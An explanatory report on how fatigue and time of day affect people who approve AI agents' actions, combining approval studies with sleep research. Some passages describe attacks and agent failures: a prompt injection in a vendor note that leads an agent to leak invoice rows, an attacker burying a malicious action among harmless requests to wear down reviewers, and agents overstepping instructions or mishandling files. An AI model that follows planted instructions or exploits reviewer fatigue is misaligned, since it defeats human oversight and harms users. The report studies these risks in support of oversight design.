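# Human approval of AI agent actions at night: fatigue, time of day and the design of oversight

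## What does a person do when approving an AI agent's action out of hours?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or changing records, to complete a task. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and keep computer systems running. Because a wrong action can expose data or cut off a service, many agents have an approval gate, where the agent must stop until a person, the approver, accepts or refuses the proposed action. Developers seem to want such gates. Those surveyed in *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) did not want AI to patch or reconfigure live systems without human authority.

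A person is asked to approve only some of an agent's actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which one set of rules blocks dangerous actions, another allows low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. Commercial products differ in which actions need approval. According to Microsoft's *Run modes* documentation, its agent for managing cloud systems asks before acting in Review mode, but acts first and reports afterwards in Autonomous mode. Microsoft recommends Review for faults in live systems, although new incident response plans use Autonomous by default. Amazon Web Services (AWS) only began letting its rival agent change customers' systems in August 2026. In the test that Takayama (2026) describes in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, every change needed an operator's approval. The AWS documentation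 that Takayama quotes adds that the agent will not delete resources even if the operator approves.

Computer systems fail at all hours, so some approval requests reach people who are tired, alone or have just woken up. No published study appears to measure how approval of agent actions varies with the time of day. Any estimate has to rely on related evidence, such as daytime experiments on approval, sleep research and records of night-time errors. How well that evidence applies depends on what the approver has to do.

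We can adapt an example from one of Microsoft's blogs by moving it to 3 a.m. A web application can no longer reach its database. The agent finds that the database refuses connections from the public network and that the application has no private route to it. The fastest fix is to open the database to public access and admit any service hosted on Microsoft's cloud. A slower, stricter fix is to admit only the application's own addresses. The slowest and safest is to build a private connection. In our version, the database is live and holds customer records, and the agent pages an engineer and waits for an answer. In the published example, the person approved the fastest option to restore service quickly, though the agent's own list marked it for non-production use.

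### The approver's task

The engineer first has to notice the request. If they are asleep, this depends mostly on the pager waking them. An engineer at a desk with a stream of alerts needs sustained attention, the ability to keep watch over something dull for a long time. The main difficulty is noticing that the fortieth prompt of the night differs from the previous thirty-nine.

The approver then has to put the request in context, largely from memory. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, argue that an approver must know what the user originally allowed, exactly what the agent is about to do, and how earlier steps connect the two. A conventional prompt covers only part of the second point. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note then lead the agent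 to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. Only someone who remembers the restriction and knows what went into the file can see the problem.

Recovering that history takes time and effort. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a short prompt and 38.6 seconds with a full log of events. Participants' workload ratings rose from 27 to 44 on a standard 100-point questionnaire.

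Some of the context isn't in any log. Cutover's *Why “humans in the loop” isn’t optional* (2026), a blog post from a seller of incident-response software, gives some plausible examples: the biggest customer is halfway through a migration, two other teams are already working on a related fault, or a freeze on changes begins in four hours. In the database case, the missing fact might be that the security team closed public access on purpose that afternoon, and the colleague who would know this is in bed.

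To predict the effect of the change, the approver has to keep several facts in mind at once, including which other systems could reach the database once it is open, whether a caller would still need a password, and who has one. A change that is easy to reverse can still do permanent harm, because closing the access in the morning will not undo any copying of records by an intruder overnight. I suspect that a prompt reading "restore connectivity" helps less with predicting these effects than with any other step.

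The engineer should also check the agent's evidence, which takes reasoning and some willingness to doubt. In an example from AWS, the agent used logs and traces from several tools to match the start of a database slowdown to the time someone dropped an index, the structure that lets a database find rows quickly. To confirm that explanation, an approver has to open at least some of the same logs. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS just shipped an AI on-call engineer. We tested it* praises the evidence the agent gathers but warns that it can confidently name the wrong cause. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, and 62.6% of those surveyed doubted the actions that agents claimed to be taking.

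The engineer then accepts the proposed action, refuses it, or defers it until a better-placed approver is available. Software does not always allow deferral. The sample prompt in Microsoft's documentation, for example, has only Approve and Deny buttons. Refusal can be ambiguous, because it may reject one action or a whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish the two. Otherwise, an engineer who refuses to open the database at 3:00 may be asked to approve a slight variation at 3:05.

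Few people do all of this every time, even by day. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions from Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default (people could pick more than one answer). Most (76.6%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These are self-reports, so they probably overstate how careful people are. The fair comparison for a tired approver is how people actually approve during the day, which already involves a good deal of skimming.

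### Who is awake at 3 a.m.?

The person who answers could be in one of several quite different states.

A night-shift worker is awake, on duty and perhaps rested after sleeping during the day. They have watched the system since the evening, so they already have much of the context. But if their body clock is still set to sleeping at night, it most favours sleep at roughly 3 to 5 a.m., the circadian low.

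A day worker who is still up has a different problem, which is the time since they last slept. Someone who got up at 7 a.m. has been awake for 20 hours by 3 a.m. This is often unplanned, as when a developer starts an agent after dinner and keeps answering its prompts. The developer set the task and so knows it well, but is at the circadian low and has been awake since morning.

An on-call worker is off duty and often asleep, but must respond when paged. They may have had a few hours of sleep, but they have to contend with sleep inertia, the temporary impairment that follows waking, and they start with no context. Fast agents may make this worse. AWS says its agent went from an alarm to a diagnosis and a recommended fix in under five minutes, and promises elsewhere that on-call engineers will "wake up to a root cause". An engineer who investigates by hand spends the first minutes gathering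 facts, and wakes up while doing it. With an agent, the decision can be the first thing on the screen. The temptation to approve is obvious, and Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* lists quick fixes that let engineers "get back to sleep" among the product's uses.

These conditions can overlap. An engineer who works all day, goes to bed at midnight and gets a page at 1 a.m. is affected by both long hours awake and sleep inertia.

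### How much do agents work outside office hours?

The best public figures concern coding agents, and they cover days of the week, not hours of the day. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* counts pull requests (proposed code changes) that carry an agent's mark in public code on GitHub. Between 11 May and 31 October 2026, agents opened 2.3% fewer on an average weekend day than on an average weekday.

That headline number is uncertain because about two-thirds of the volume comes from one agent, Claude Code, whose count Amplifying's *Methodology* classes as an estimate. An earlier version of the same table, in Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*, put the weekend dip at 11%, and most of the difference comes from Claude Code. The figures for the Copilot agent, Devin and Jules are more reliable, because these agents act through their own accounts or workflows and Amplifying can count that work exactly.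 At least in public projects, the three together do 9.5% less on a weekend day than on a weekday in the later table, and 9.1% less in the earlier one.

There is only indirect evidence about what time of day approval requests arrive. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 37.2% of code changes involving AI were made outside working hours, compared with 35.8% of comparable human changes. The difference is tiny, and the AI changes mostly came from people using tools such as ChatGPT, not from agents working alone. The more useful finding is that over a third of both kinds of change happen outside working hours. Neither source counts approval requests, so the number that arrive at 3 a.m. is unknown.

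### Tired of prompts, short of sleep or short of colleagues

Fatigue means at least two things here. One is approval fatigue, a decline in attention caused by many similar requests, which can happen at any hour and however well the person has slept. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes users clicking approve reflexively as a result. A third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful about requests over time, and one interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

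Sleep-related fatigue is a reduced ability to perform caused by lost sleep, long periods awake or the time on the body clock. It can affect an engineer even if they have had no other approval request all week.

Transport researchers make a similar distinction. *Fatigue in road traffic*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, separates sleep-related from task-related fatigue. *Fatigue in Aviation* traces sleepiness mainly to lost sleep, time awake and a disrupted body clock, and mental fatigue mainly to workload and time on task. Hard work can tire people even when they haven't lost sleep. In *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction*, volunteers reported about 25% more fatigue after a harder version of a multitasking test than after an easier one. Approval fatigue is closer to task-related fatigue, but it involves habit as well as effort. Someone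 who doesn't feel tired may still click through the next prompt because the last 200 were harmless.

The two kinds of fatigue also interact. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, a review about drivers, concludes that the time of day affects how fatigue from a task develops. A night-shift worker with a long queue of prompts could well have both kinds, and an observer would struggle to tell them apart. They need different remedies, because sending fewer prompts eases approval fatigue but not the sleepiness of someone who has been awake for 20 hours.

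Off-hours are nights, weekends and holidays, when fewer staff are at work. The effects of low staffing are separate from those of fatigue and time of day. An engineer approving a change on a Saturday afternoon may be well rested but have nobody to ask about the security team's plans. A record of more mistakes at night could therefore reflect sleepiness, fewer colleagues to consult, or both.

### Counting the errors

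Measuring any of this requires a way to score an approver. The catch rate is the share of dangerous proposed actions that the approver refuses, and the miss rate is the rest. A wrongful refusal is a safe action that the approver turns down. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 5 of them dangerous, and the approver decides them all:

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1 (missed) | 4 (caught) | 5 |
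| Safe | 975 | 20 (wrongful refusals) | 995 |
| Total | 976 | 24 | 1,000 |

In this invented example, the catch rate is 80% (4 of 5 unsafe actions), the miss rate is 20%, and the wrongful refusal rate is about 2% (20 of 995 safe actions). The catch rate is probably too high, since participants in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues missed 55% of unsafe actions with a short prompt.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of an approver when dangerous actions are this rare. The approver in the table is right 979 times out of 1,000, while someone who approved everything without looking would be right 995 times. A company would also have trouble spotting a bad night in its own logs. If tiredness cut the catch rate from 80% to 60%, the approver would miss only one more dangerous action per 1,000 proposals, and someone would have to recognise that miss.

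Automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation without adequately checking whether it is right, can cause a person to miss problems whether or not they are tired. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring algorithms, uses a formal definition from Mosier and colleagues that includes two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the engineer accepts a mistaken diagnosis and opens the database. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when the agent gives no warning about customer records and the engineer doesn't think to ask.

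Computer advice can have a large effect on people's decisions. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. The experiment varied case complexity and interruptions, but not how much the participants had slept.

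## How often do people catch a dangerous action in ordinary conditions?

In the largest test so far, people refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reported this figure in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), its announcement that an automated check would replace most of the agent's approval prompts. Smaller studies of somewhat different tasks found catch rates of around 40%. The catch rate in ordinary conditions limits how far it can fall at night, so it matters which figure applies.

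### One dangerous command in a long session

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked with the agent in a purpose-built environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

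Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a classifier (here, a second AI model that judges each proposed action) blocks risky actions and lets the rest go ahead. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
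| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, about 5%. Having them review every command that passed the check would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many were in each group or how it chose the position of the fake prompt. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, some of the decline reflects differences between the groups. But the check's block rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. Approval fatigue seems the most likely explanation for most of the drop.

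Session length and time of day are separate factors, though. A tester could reach the fiftieth prompt by mid-morning. An on-call engineer paged at 3 a.m. may be answering the first prompt of the session, which puts them nearer the 17% end of the range, before accounting for any effect of sleep. A night-shift worker who has approved routine changes since the evening is nearer the 5% end.

The 13.6% figure may not apply to an engineer looking after a live system. The testers had no project of their own to lose. Knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful, but the lack of stakes probably mattered more. It is also unclear how skilled they were. Anthropic's text calls them "professional testers", but a chart caption reproduced in Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement, calls them "paid developers".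 Anthropic also doesn't say how often they refused safe commands, so nobody can tell how much of the 13.6% came from recognizing danger and how much from a general habit of refusing.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product that contains the check. Willison accepts that constant prompting doesn't produce safe behaviour, but asks for more independent confirmation of the company's claim to have defeated attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's earlier account of the system, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. It also says that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.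 Neither document measures how much such a person would catch.

### People who look harder still miss a lot

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring that. In the study, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each worked on six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the supplied checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Reviewing finished code is different from permitting an action, but both involve noticing that something plausible is wrong.

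In 65 of the 71 cases, people went beyond the compulsory check, for example by running the code again or asking the agent to review it. In 40 cases they examined a risk that the task raised, in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in 30 they recognised it. One defective function added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this at once, but rerunning the supplied example never would. An engineer who opens an agent's logs at 3 a.m. also has to know what would look different if the agent were wrong.

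Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they had done. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

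Vigilance seems to wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. The share of defects fixed also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first-round results. Practice could explain some of this, but one participant said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect a trap.

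Suspicion of traps probably explains much of the gap between 39% and 13.6%. Four of the six tasks in this experiment contained a defect, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Hossain and colleagues, whose participants caught 45% of unsafe actions with a short prompt, also asked people to judge actions as their main task rather than as an interruption to other work. Anthropic's setup is more like daily work than either of these experiments.

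There are two daytime baselines. Someone clicking through a stream of prompts might catch 5% to 17% of dangerous actions, while someone with the time and a reason to look might catch about 40%. The second rate can fall much further at night than the first, which is already low. A company that pages an engineer to approve a change to a live database is presumably counting on the second kind of review.

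### What approval looks like in daily use

Anthropic says Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so even a perfect approver would accept nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Changes over time are a little more informative. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. This looks like habituation, but the agents may have improved. Reviews also took longer, possibly because reviewers had a backlog. There is less sign of a decline among users as a whole. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding-agent sessions, users interrupted or pushed back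 on their agents at roughly stable rates from January to September 2026.

Many users turn approval prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31 (some of them also among the 80), the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

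Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity of 7 or more out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

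The comparison is useful because it covers real projects, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. Flagged sessions are also unusual, so 6.3% is not the rate of harm in ordinary use. It is also not the share of dangerous actions that people miss. The comparison still shows that harm of this kind gets past manual approval in practice.

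### Why do plans get more scrutiny than commands?

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't approve everything by reflex.

Part of the difference is that people can reject a plan simply to get it revised. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents. The developers described planning as a negotiation. They would question the agent's choices, such as why it wanted two classes, and correct it until the plan was good enough. Many rejected plans are probably early drafts with nothing dangerous in them.

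People also have firmer opinions about plans than about individual commands. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. People who let the agent choose the commands have no particular expectations to check each one against. Commands also far outnumber plans. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each instruction led to around ten actions. And a plan describes its purpose in ordinary language, while a command can be hard for even an expert to understand.

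The interviews suggest another explanation as well. Developers trusted the plan to show what the agent would do. One said of the agent's intermediate steps, "I don't care what it does in between." Most developers rarely watched an agent work, and they skimmed when they did. They relied on planning, limits set beforehand and, above all, reviewing the result, though they often checked that tests passed instead of reading the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that people skipped live monitoring partly because they gave agents small, quick tasks. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers, and these habits may have changed now that agents take on much longer jobs. But one developer who integrated code into a larger system read and approved every line, which suggests that people adjust their effort to the stakes.

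Reviewing the result is too late to prevent irreversible harm. An on-call engineer who is woken to approve a proposed fix may never have seen a plan. They first get involved when the fix is proposed, which is the stage people usually review least closely.

Even people who take an active part in the larger decisions may end up following the agent's preferences. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a trial in which 50 specialists analysed data with an agent and recommended a policy. For each of several choices between two defensible options, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. On the analytical choices, participants went with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Following the agent wasn't a mistake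 in this trial, because both options were defensible.

### Can asking less often be safer?

If attention runs down with each request, a company could make its system less safe by asking about more actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation of this. The dataset has 125 proposed actions, of which Turan labelled 83 as needing approval or blocking. Simple rules and an AI model give each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold go ahead automatically, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability is

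r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has already handled, C is the reviewer's capacity, and r_min is the minimum reliability, set at 0.2. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until ℓ reaches C. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 50% at the fiftieth request and reaches the 20% minimum at the sixty-fifth.

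A dangerous action can therefore get through in two ways. With a high threshold, the system approves it without asking. With a low one, the action reaches a reviewer worn out by harmless requests. Turan varied the threshold to find the share of actions that the system should send to the reviewer to let the fewest dangerous ones through:

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when sending everything |
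|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking for approval of every action was worse in all three cases. An attacker can exploit the same mechanism. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, an attacker who hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack only started to work at about 100 harmless actions.

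No one has fitted this curve to real people. Turan says the result follows directly from assuming a reviewer who tires, and that a human study is still to come. The assumed catch rates also seem too high. Turan's fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action and the exhausted one still catches 20%, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early in their sessions. If real approvers start that low, fatigue can lower their catch rate by at most 17 points, not 80, and the penalty for asking about everything would be much smaller or might disappear. The curve would suit a careful reviewer better, but the formula has no term for rest, hours awake or time of day, so it gives a reviewer who has handled 30 requests the same reliability at 3 p.m. and 3 a.m.

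*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports a second simulation, in which each prompt makes the simulated user more likely to approve the next one. The ranking of approval policies changes with the assumed strength of that effect. The paper's conclusion that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are important is narrower than Turan's and easier to accept.

### Nobody has published approvals by the hour

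None of these sources breaks down approvals by time of day. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) comes closest. It remarks that earlier studies suggest developers are more willing to accept suggested code outside working hours. But a suggestion is much easier to undo than an action on a live system, and "outside working hours" covers weekends as well as nights.

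Companies that run agents could count approvals by hour from their own logs, but the raw numbers would be misleading. An anonymous analysis of coding-agent conversations, *midnight session analysis (2-5am)*, shows this, although it measures whether the task got resolved, not whether anyone approved an action. Users resolved 60.4% of conversations between 2 and 5 a.m., compared with 27.5% in the evening. This difference is weak evidence that people work better at night, because one user accounted for 171 of the 219 night-time conversations and resolved about 65% at almost any hour. The evening rate was low largely because of 330 conversations with no username attached, which hardly ever ended in a resolution. Removing them raised the evening rate to 43.7%.

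Approval logs would have the same problem, since the few people who answer prompts at 3 a.m. may be unusually experienced or committed, or in another time zone. The requests also differ, because night-time prompts to an on-call engineer come disproportionately from emergencies, when a drastic fix may be the right one. Other night-time work produces no prompts. The robotics company Nuro, for example, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has engineers review the results by morning.

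A fair test would compare how the same approvers handle similar requests by day and by night, including some requests that the experimenters know to be dangerous. Anthropic's fake prompt would work for this if each person received several at randomly chosen hours.

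## What do long waking hours and the body clock do to judgement?

For decades, sleep researchers have tested rested and tired people by day and by night, but with reaction-time tests and gambling games rather than approval requests. Staying up all night weakens sustained attention the most and reasoning about a problem that doesn't change the least. It also makes people much worse at adjusting their decisions when the facts change, which is a serious handicap during an incident.

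### Sleep pressure and the body clock

Most models of fatigue build on the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély introduced in 1982. One process is sleep pressure, which rises while a person is awake and drains away during sleep. The other is the body clock, which promotes wakefulness by day and withdraws that support at night. Skeldon and Dijk (2025), in *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation*, set out the equations. With sleep pressure (H) scaled to run from 0 to 1, they are:

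Awake: H(t) = 1 − (1 − H₀) × e^(−t/18.2)

Asleep: H(t) = H₀ × e^(−t/4.2)

H₀ is the pressure when the person woke up or fell asleep, and t is the number of hours since then. The constants, 18.2 and 4.2 hours, set how quickly pressure rises and falls. According to *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment*, they come from a study of only eight healthy people.

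An engineer who gets up at 7 a.m. with a sleep pressure of 0.2 would reach 1 − 0.8 × e^(−8/18.2), or about 0.48, by 3 p.m., after eight hours awake. The pressure would be 0.67 at 11 p.m. and 0.73 at 3 a.m. The starting value matters little by then, since someone who began the day at 0.1 would reach 0.70. Pressure rises more slowly as it gets higher, so on this measure alone 3 a.m. is only slightly worse than 11 p.m.

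The body clock accounts for much of the remaining difference. In the model, a person falls asleep when pressure reaches a threshold that moves up and down over the day:

Threshold = 0.67 + 0.12 × C(t)

C(t) is a smooth wave that runs from 1 at the clock's daily peak to −1 at its low. Putting the low at 4 a.m. gives these values, with the last column calculated before rounding:

| | Hours awake | Sleep pressure | Threshold | Pressure minus threshold |
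|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day worker, 3 p.m. | 8 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.30 |
| Day worker, 11 p.m. | 16 | 0.67 | 0.64 | +0.03 |
| Day worker, 3 a.m. | 20 | 0.73 | 0.55 | +0.18 |
| Night worker up since 7 p.m., 3 a.m. | 8 | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.07 |

At 11 p.m., around their normal bedtime, the day worker has just crossed the threshold. By 3 a.m. they are about six times as far above it, and more than half of that change comes from the threshold falling. Skeldon and Dijk say that staying awake above the threshold takes "wake effort". They also put the clock's low nearer 6 a.m. in young adults. With that timing, the day worker is just below the threshold at 11 p.m. and 0.15 above it at 3 a.m., so the increase is similar.

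The night worker, who has slept during the day, has the same sleep pressure as the day worker in mid-afternoon but is much closer to falling asleep. Good daytime sleep helps a great deal, but it does not make 3 a.m. equivalent to 3 p.m. An on-call worker who went to bed at 11 p.m. would have a sleep pressure of only about 0.26 by 3 a.m., although sleep inertia then causes a separate problem.

These numbers predict when people fall asleep, not how many mistakes they make. Someone six times as far above the threshold won't necessarily make six times as many errors, so researchers have to test performance directly. Skeldon and Dijk point out that nobody has found anything in the body that corresponds to the threshold, and that longer time constants may predict performance better.

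### How often does attention lapse?

The usual test is the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person spends ten minutes responding as quickly as possible each time a signal appears. A lapse is a response that takes 500 milliseconds or longer. Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, explain that people don't improve at this task with practice. That makes the results easier to interpret than those of a test like arithmetic, where practice can hide the effect of lost sleep. In one experiment they describe, 13 young men stayed awake for 88 hours. Lapses increased with each day of lost sleep, and performance was consistently worse at night than by day.

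Long waking hours and the body clock affect someone who stays up late at the same time. In *Uncovering Residual Effects of Chronic Sleep Loss on Human Performance*, Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2010) separated the two effects by putting nine volunteers on a 43-hour "day", with about 33 hours awake and then 10 hours in bed. The volunteers' body clocks kept running on a cycle of roughly 24 hours, so over three weeks the researchers could test them after short and long periods awake at every point in that cycle.

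Performance was worst at the points in the body clock's cycle corresponding to about 3 to 7 a.m. and best at about 3 to 7 p.m. The body clock made little difference two hours after waking, but a very large difference after 26 hours awake. A comparison group had more time in bed, the equivalent of eight hours in every 24. Even in that group, predicted reaction times were 85% longer after 26 hours awake in the biological night than after two hours awake in the biological day.

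So the two effects don't simply add up. This favours a night-shift worker who has recently slept over a developer who started work in the morning. Cohen and colleagues tested only a few people on an extreme schedule, but earlier studies had found the same interaction.

The body clock can impair performance even without a sleepless night. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues had 47 students do four on-screen tasks at once, at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. One task was to notice red warning lights. When one of the other tasks was difficult, the 5 a.m. group noticed 64% of the lights, compared with 85% for the 5 p.m. group. The two groups otherwise performed about the same. The 5 a.m. group had probably slept less than usual, so the body clock may not explain the whole difference.

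A half-second delay in answering an approval prompt is harmless, because the prompt stays open until someone answers it. A lapse matters more when an engineer is watching for alerts or scanning a long log for the one line that contradicts the agent's diagnosis.

Some people cope with sleep loss much better than others. Van Dongen and Dinges describe 19 people who twice went 36 hours without sleep, two to four weeks apart. Consistent differences between individuals explained 67.5% of the variation in lapses. Performance while rested poorly predicted who would do badly without sleep, and the people who lapsed most weren't necessarily the worst on other tests. A company therefore could not reliably choose its night-time approvers from their daytime performance.

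### Which abilities suffer most?

A vigilance score says little about whether someone can judge a plan to open a database to the public. Pooled results from 70 articles allow a comparison across abilities. The studies covered 1,533 people, most of whom had been awake for one or two days. The table gives the average loss in standard deviations, a measure that puts different tests on a common scale, and matches each ability roughly to part of the approver's job:

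| Ability | Average loss | Where an approver needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attention (lapses) | 0.76 | Noticing an alert or an unusual prompt |
| Working memory (accuracy) | 0.56 | Keeping several connected systems in mind |
| Complex attention (accuracy) | 0.48 | Holding back a habitual click |
| Short-term memory (recall) | 0.38 | Remembering what the user allowed |
| Processing speed (accuracy) | 0.25 | Working through a log without slips |
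| Reasoning (accuracy) | 0.13 | Testing the agent's diagnosis |

The last two losses are small enough that chance could explain them. People did the speed tests largely at their own pace, which may have protected their accuracy. The reasoning result offers limited reassurance because the tests were mostly logic puzzles that supply every fact and don't change halfway through, while an approver has to find the relevant facts first. If a tired engineer skips the log entry that rules out the agent's explanation, good reasoning won't help. However, these losses mostly follow more time awake than the 20 hours in our example, so the engineer at 3 a.m. would probably do better than the table suggests.

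In a separate 2015 analysis, Wickens and three colleagues pooled studies of complex tasks. According to Clegg and colleagues' summary, lost sleep reduced performance on complex tasks considerably less than on simple ones, and the drop was about three times as large in the biological night as in the biological day. For example, if a lack of sleep lowers someone's score by 3 points in the afternoon, it would lower it by about 9 at night. This does not mean that the person misses three times as many dangerous actions.

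The pooled results in the table don't show the same body clock effect, since longer waking hours predicted larger losses of accuracy but the time of testing did not. Those studies used many different tests, which could have hidden an effect of the body clock. The experiment by Cohen and colleagues is better evidence because it deliberately varied both time awake and body clock time, and used the same test throughout. The exact multiplier for a task like approval is still unknown.

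### What do several short nights do?

An on-call engineer might never miss a whole night's sleep but still get only five or six hours a night for a week or more. Van Dongen and Dinges describe an experiment in which 34 adults spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks. Lapses kept increasing in the four-hour and six-hour groups, and two nights of eight hours in bed afterwards didn't seem to undo all the damage. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) also reports that lapses kept increasing over seven days in people who spent only three hours in bed each night.

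soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* reports that after 14 nights of six hours' sleep, people's attention had declined about as much as after one night without sleep. Only the group sleeping four hours a night declined as much as after two nights without sleep. People often repeat the six-hour result as "six hours a night is as bad as two nights without sleep", which overstates it by merging the two groups.

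The participants were bad at noticing their own decline. Their ratings of their sleepiness rose at first, then hardly changed as their performance continued to fall. The ratings didn't clearly differ between people on six hours and people on four. An engineer near the end of a bad week on call may honestly report feeling only a little tired, so asking engineers whether they are fit to approve an action is a weak safeguard.

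In the same research, lapses increased almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who gets up at 7 a.m. passes that point shortly before 11 p.m. By 3 a.m. they are more than four hours over, and any excess from earlier in the week adds to the total.

A manager may also miss the effects of chronic sleep loss in an engineer during a normal working day. In the sleep-restricted group studied by Cohen and colleagues, typical reaction times two hours after waking rose only from 256 milliseconds in the first week to 291 in the third. Reaction times after 30 hours awake rose from 667 milliseconds to about 2,000 over the same period. A long sleep restored these people for a few hours, but their performance then deteriorated much faster.

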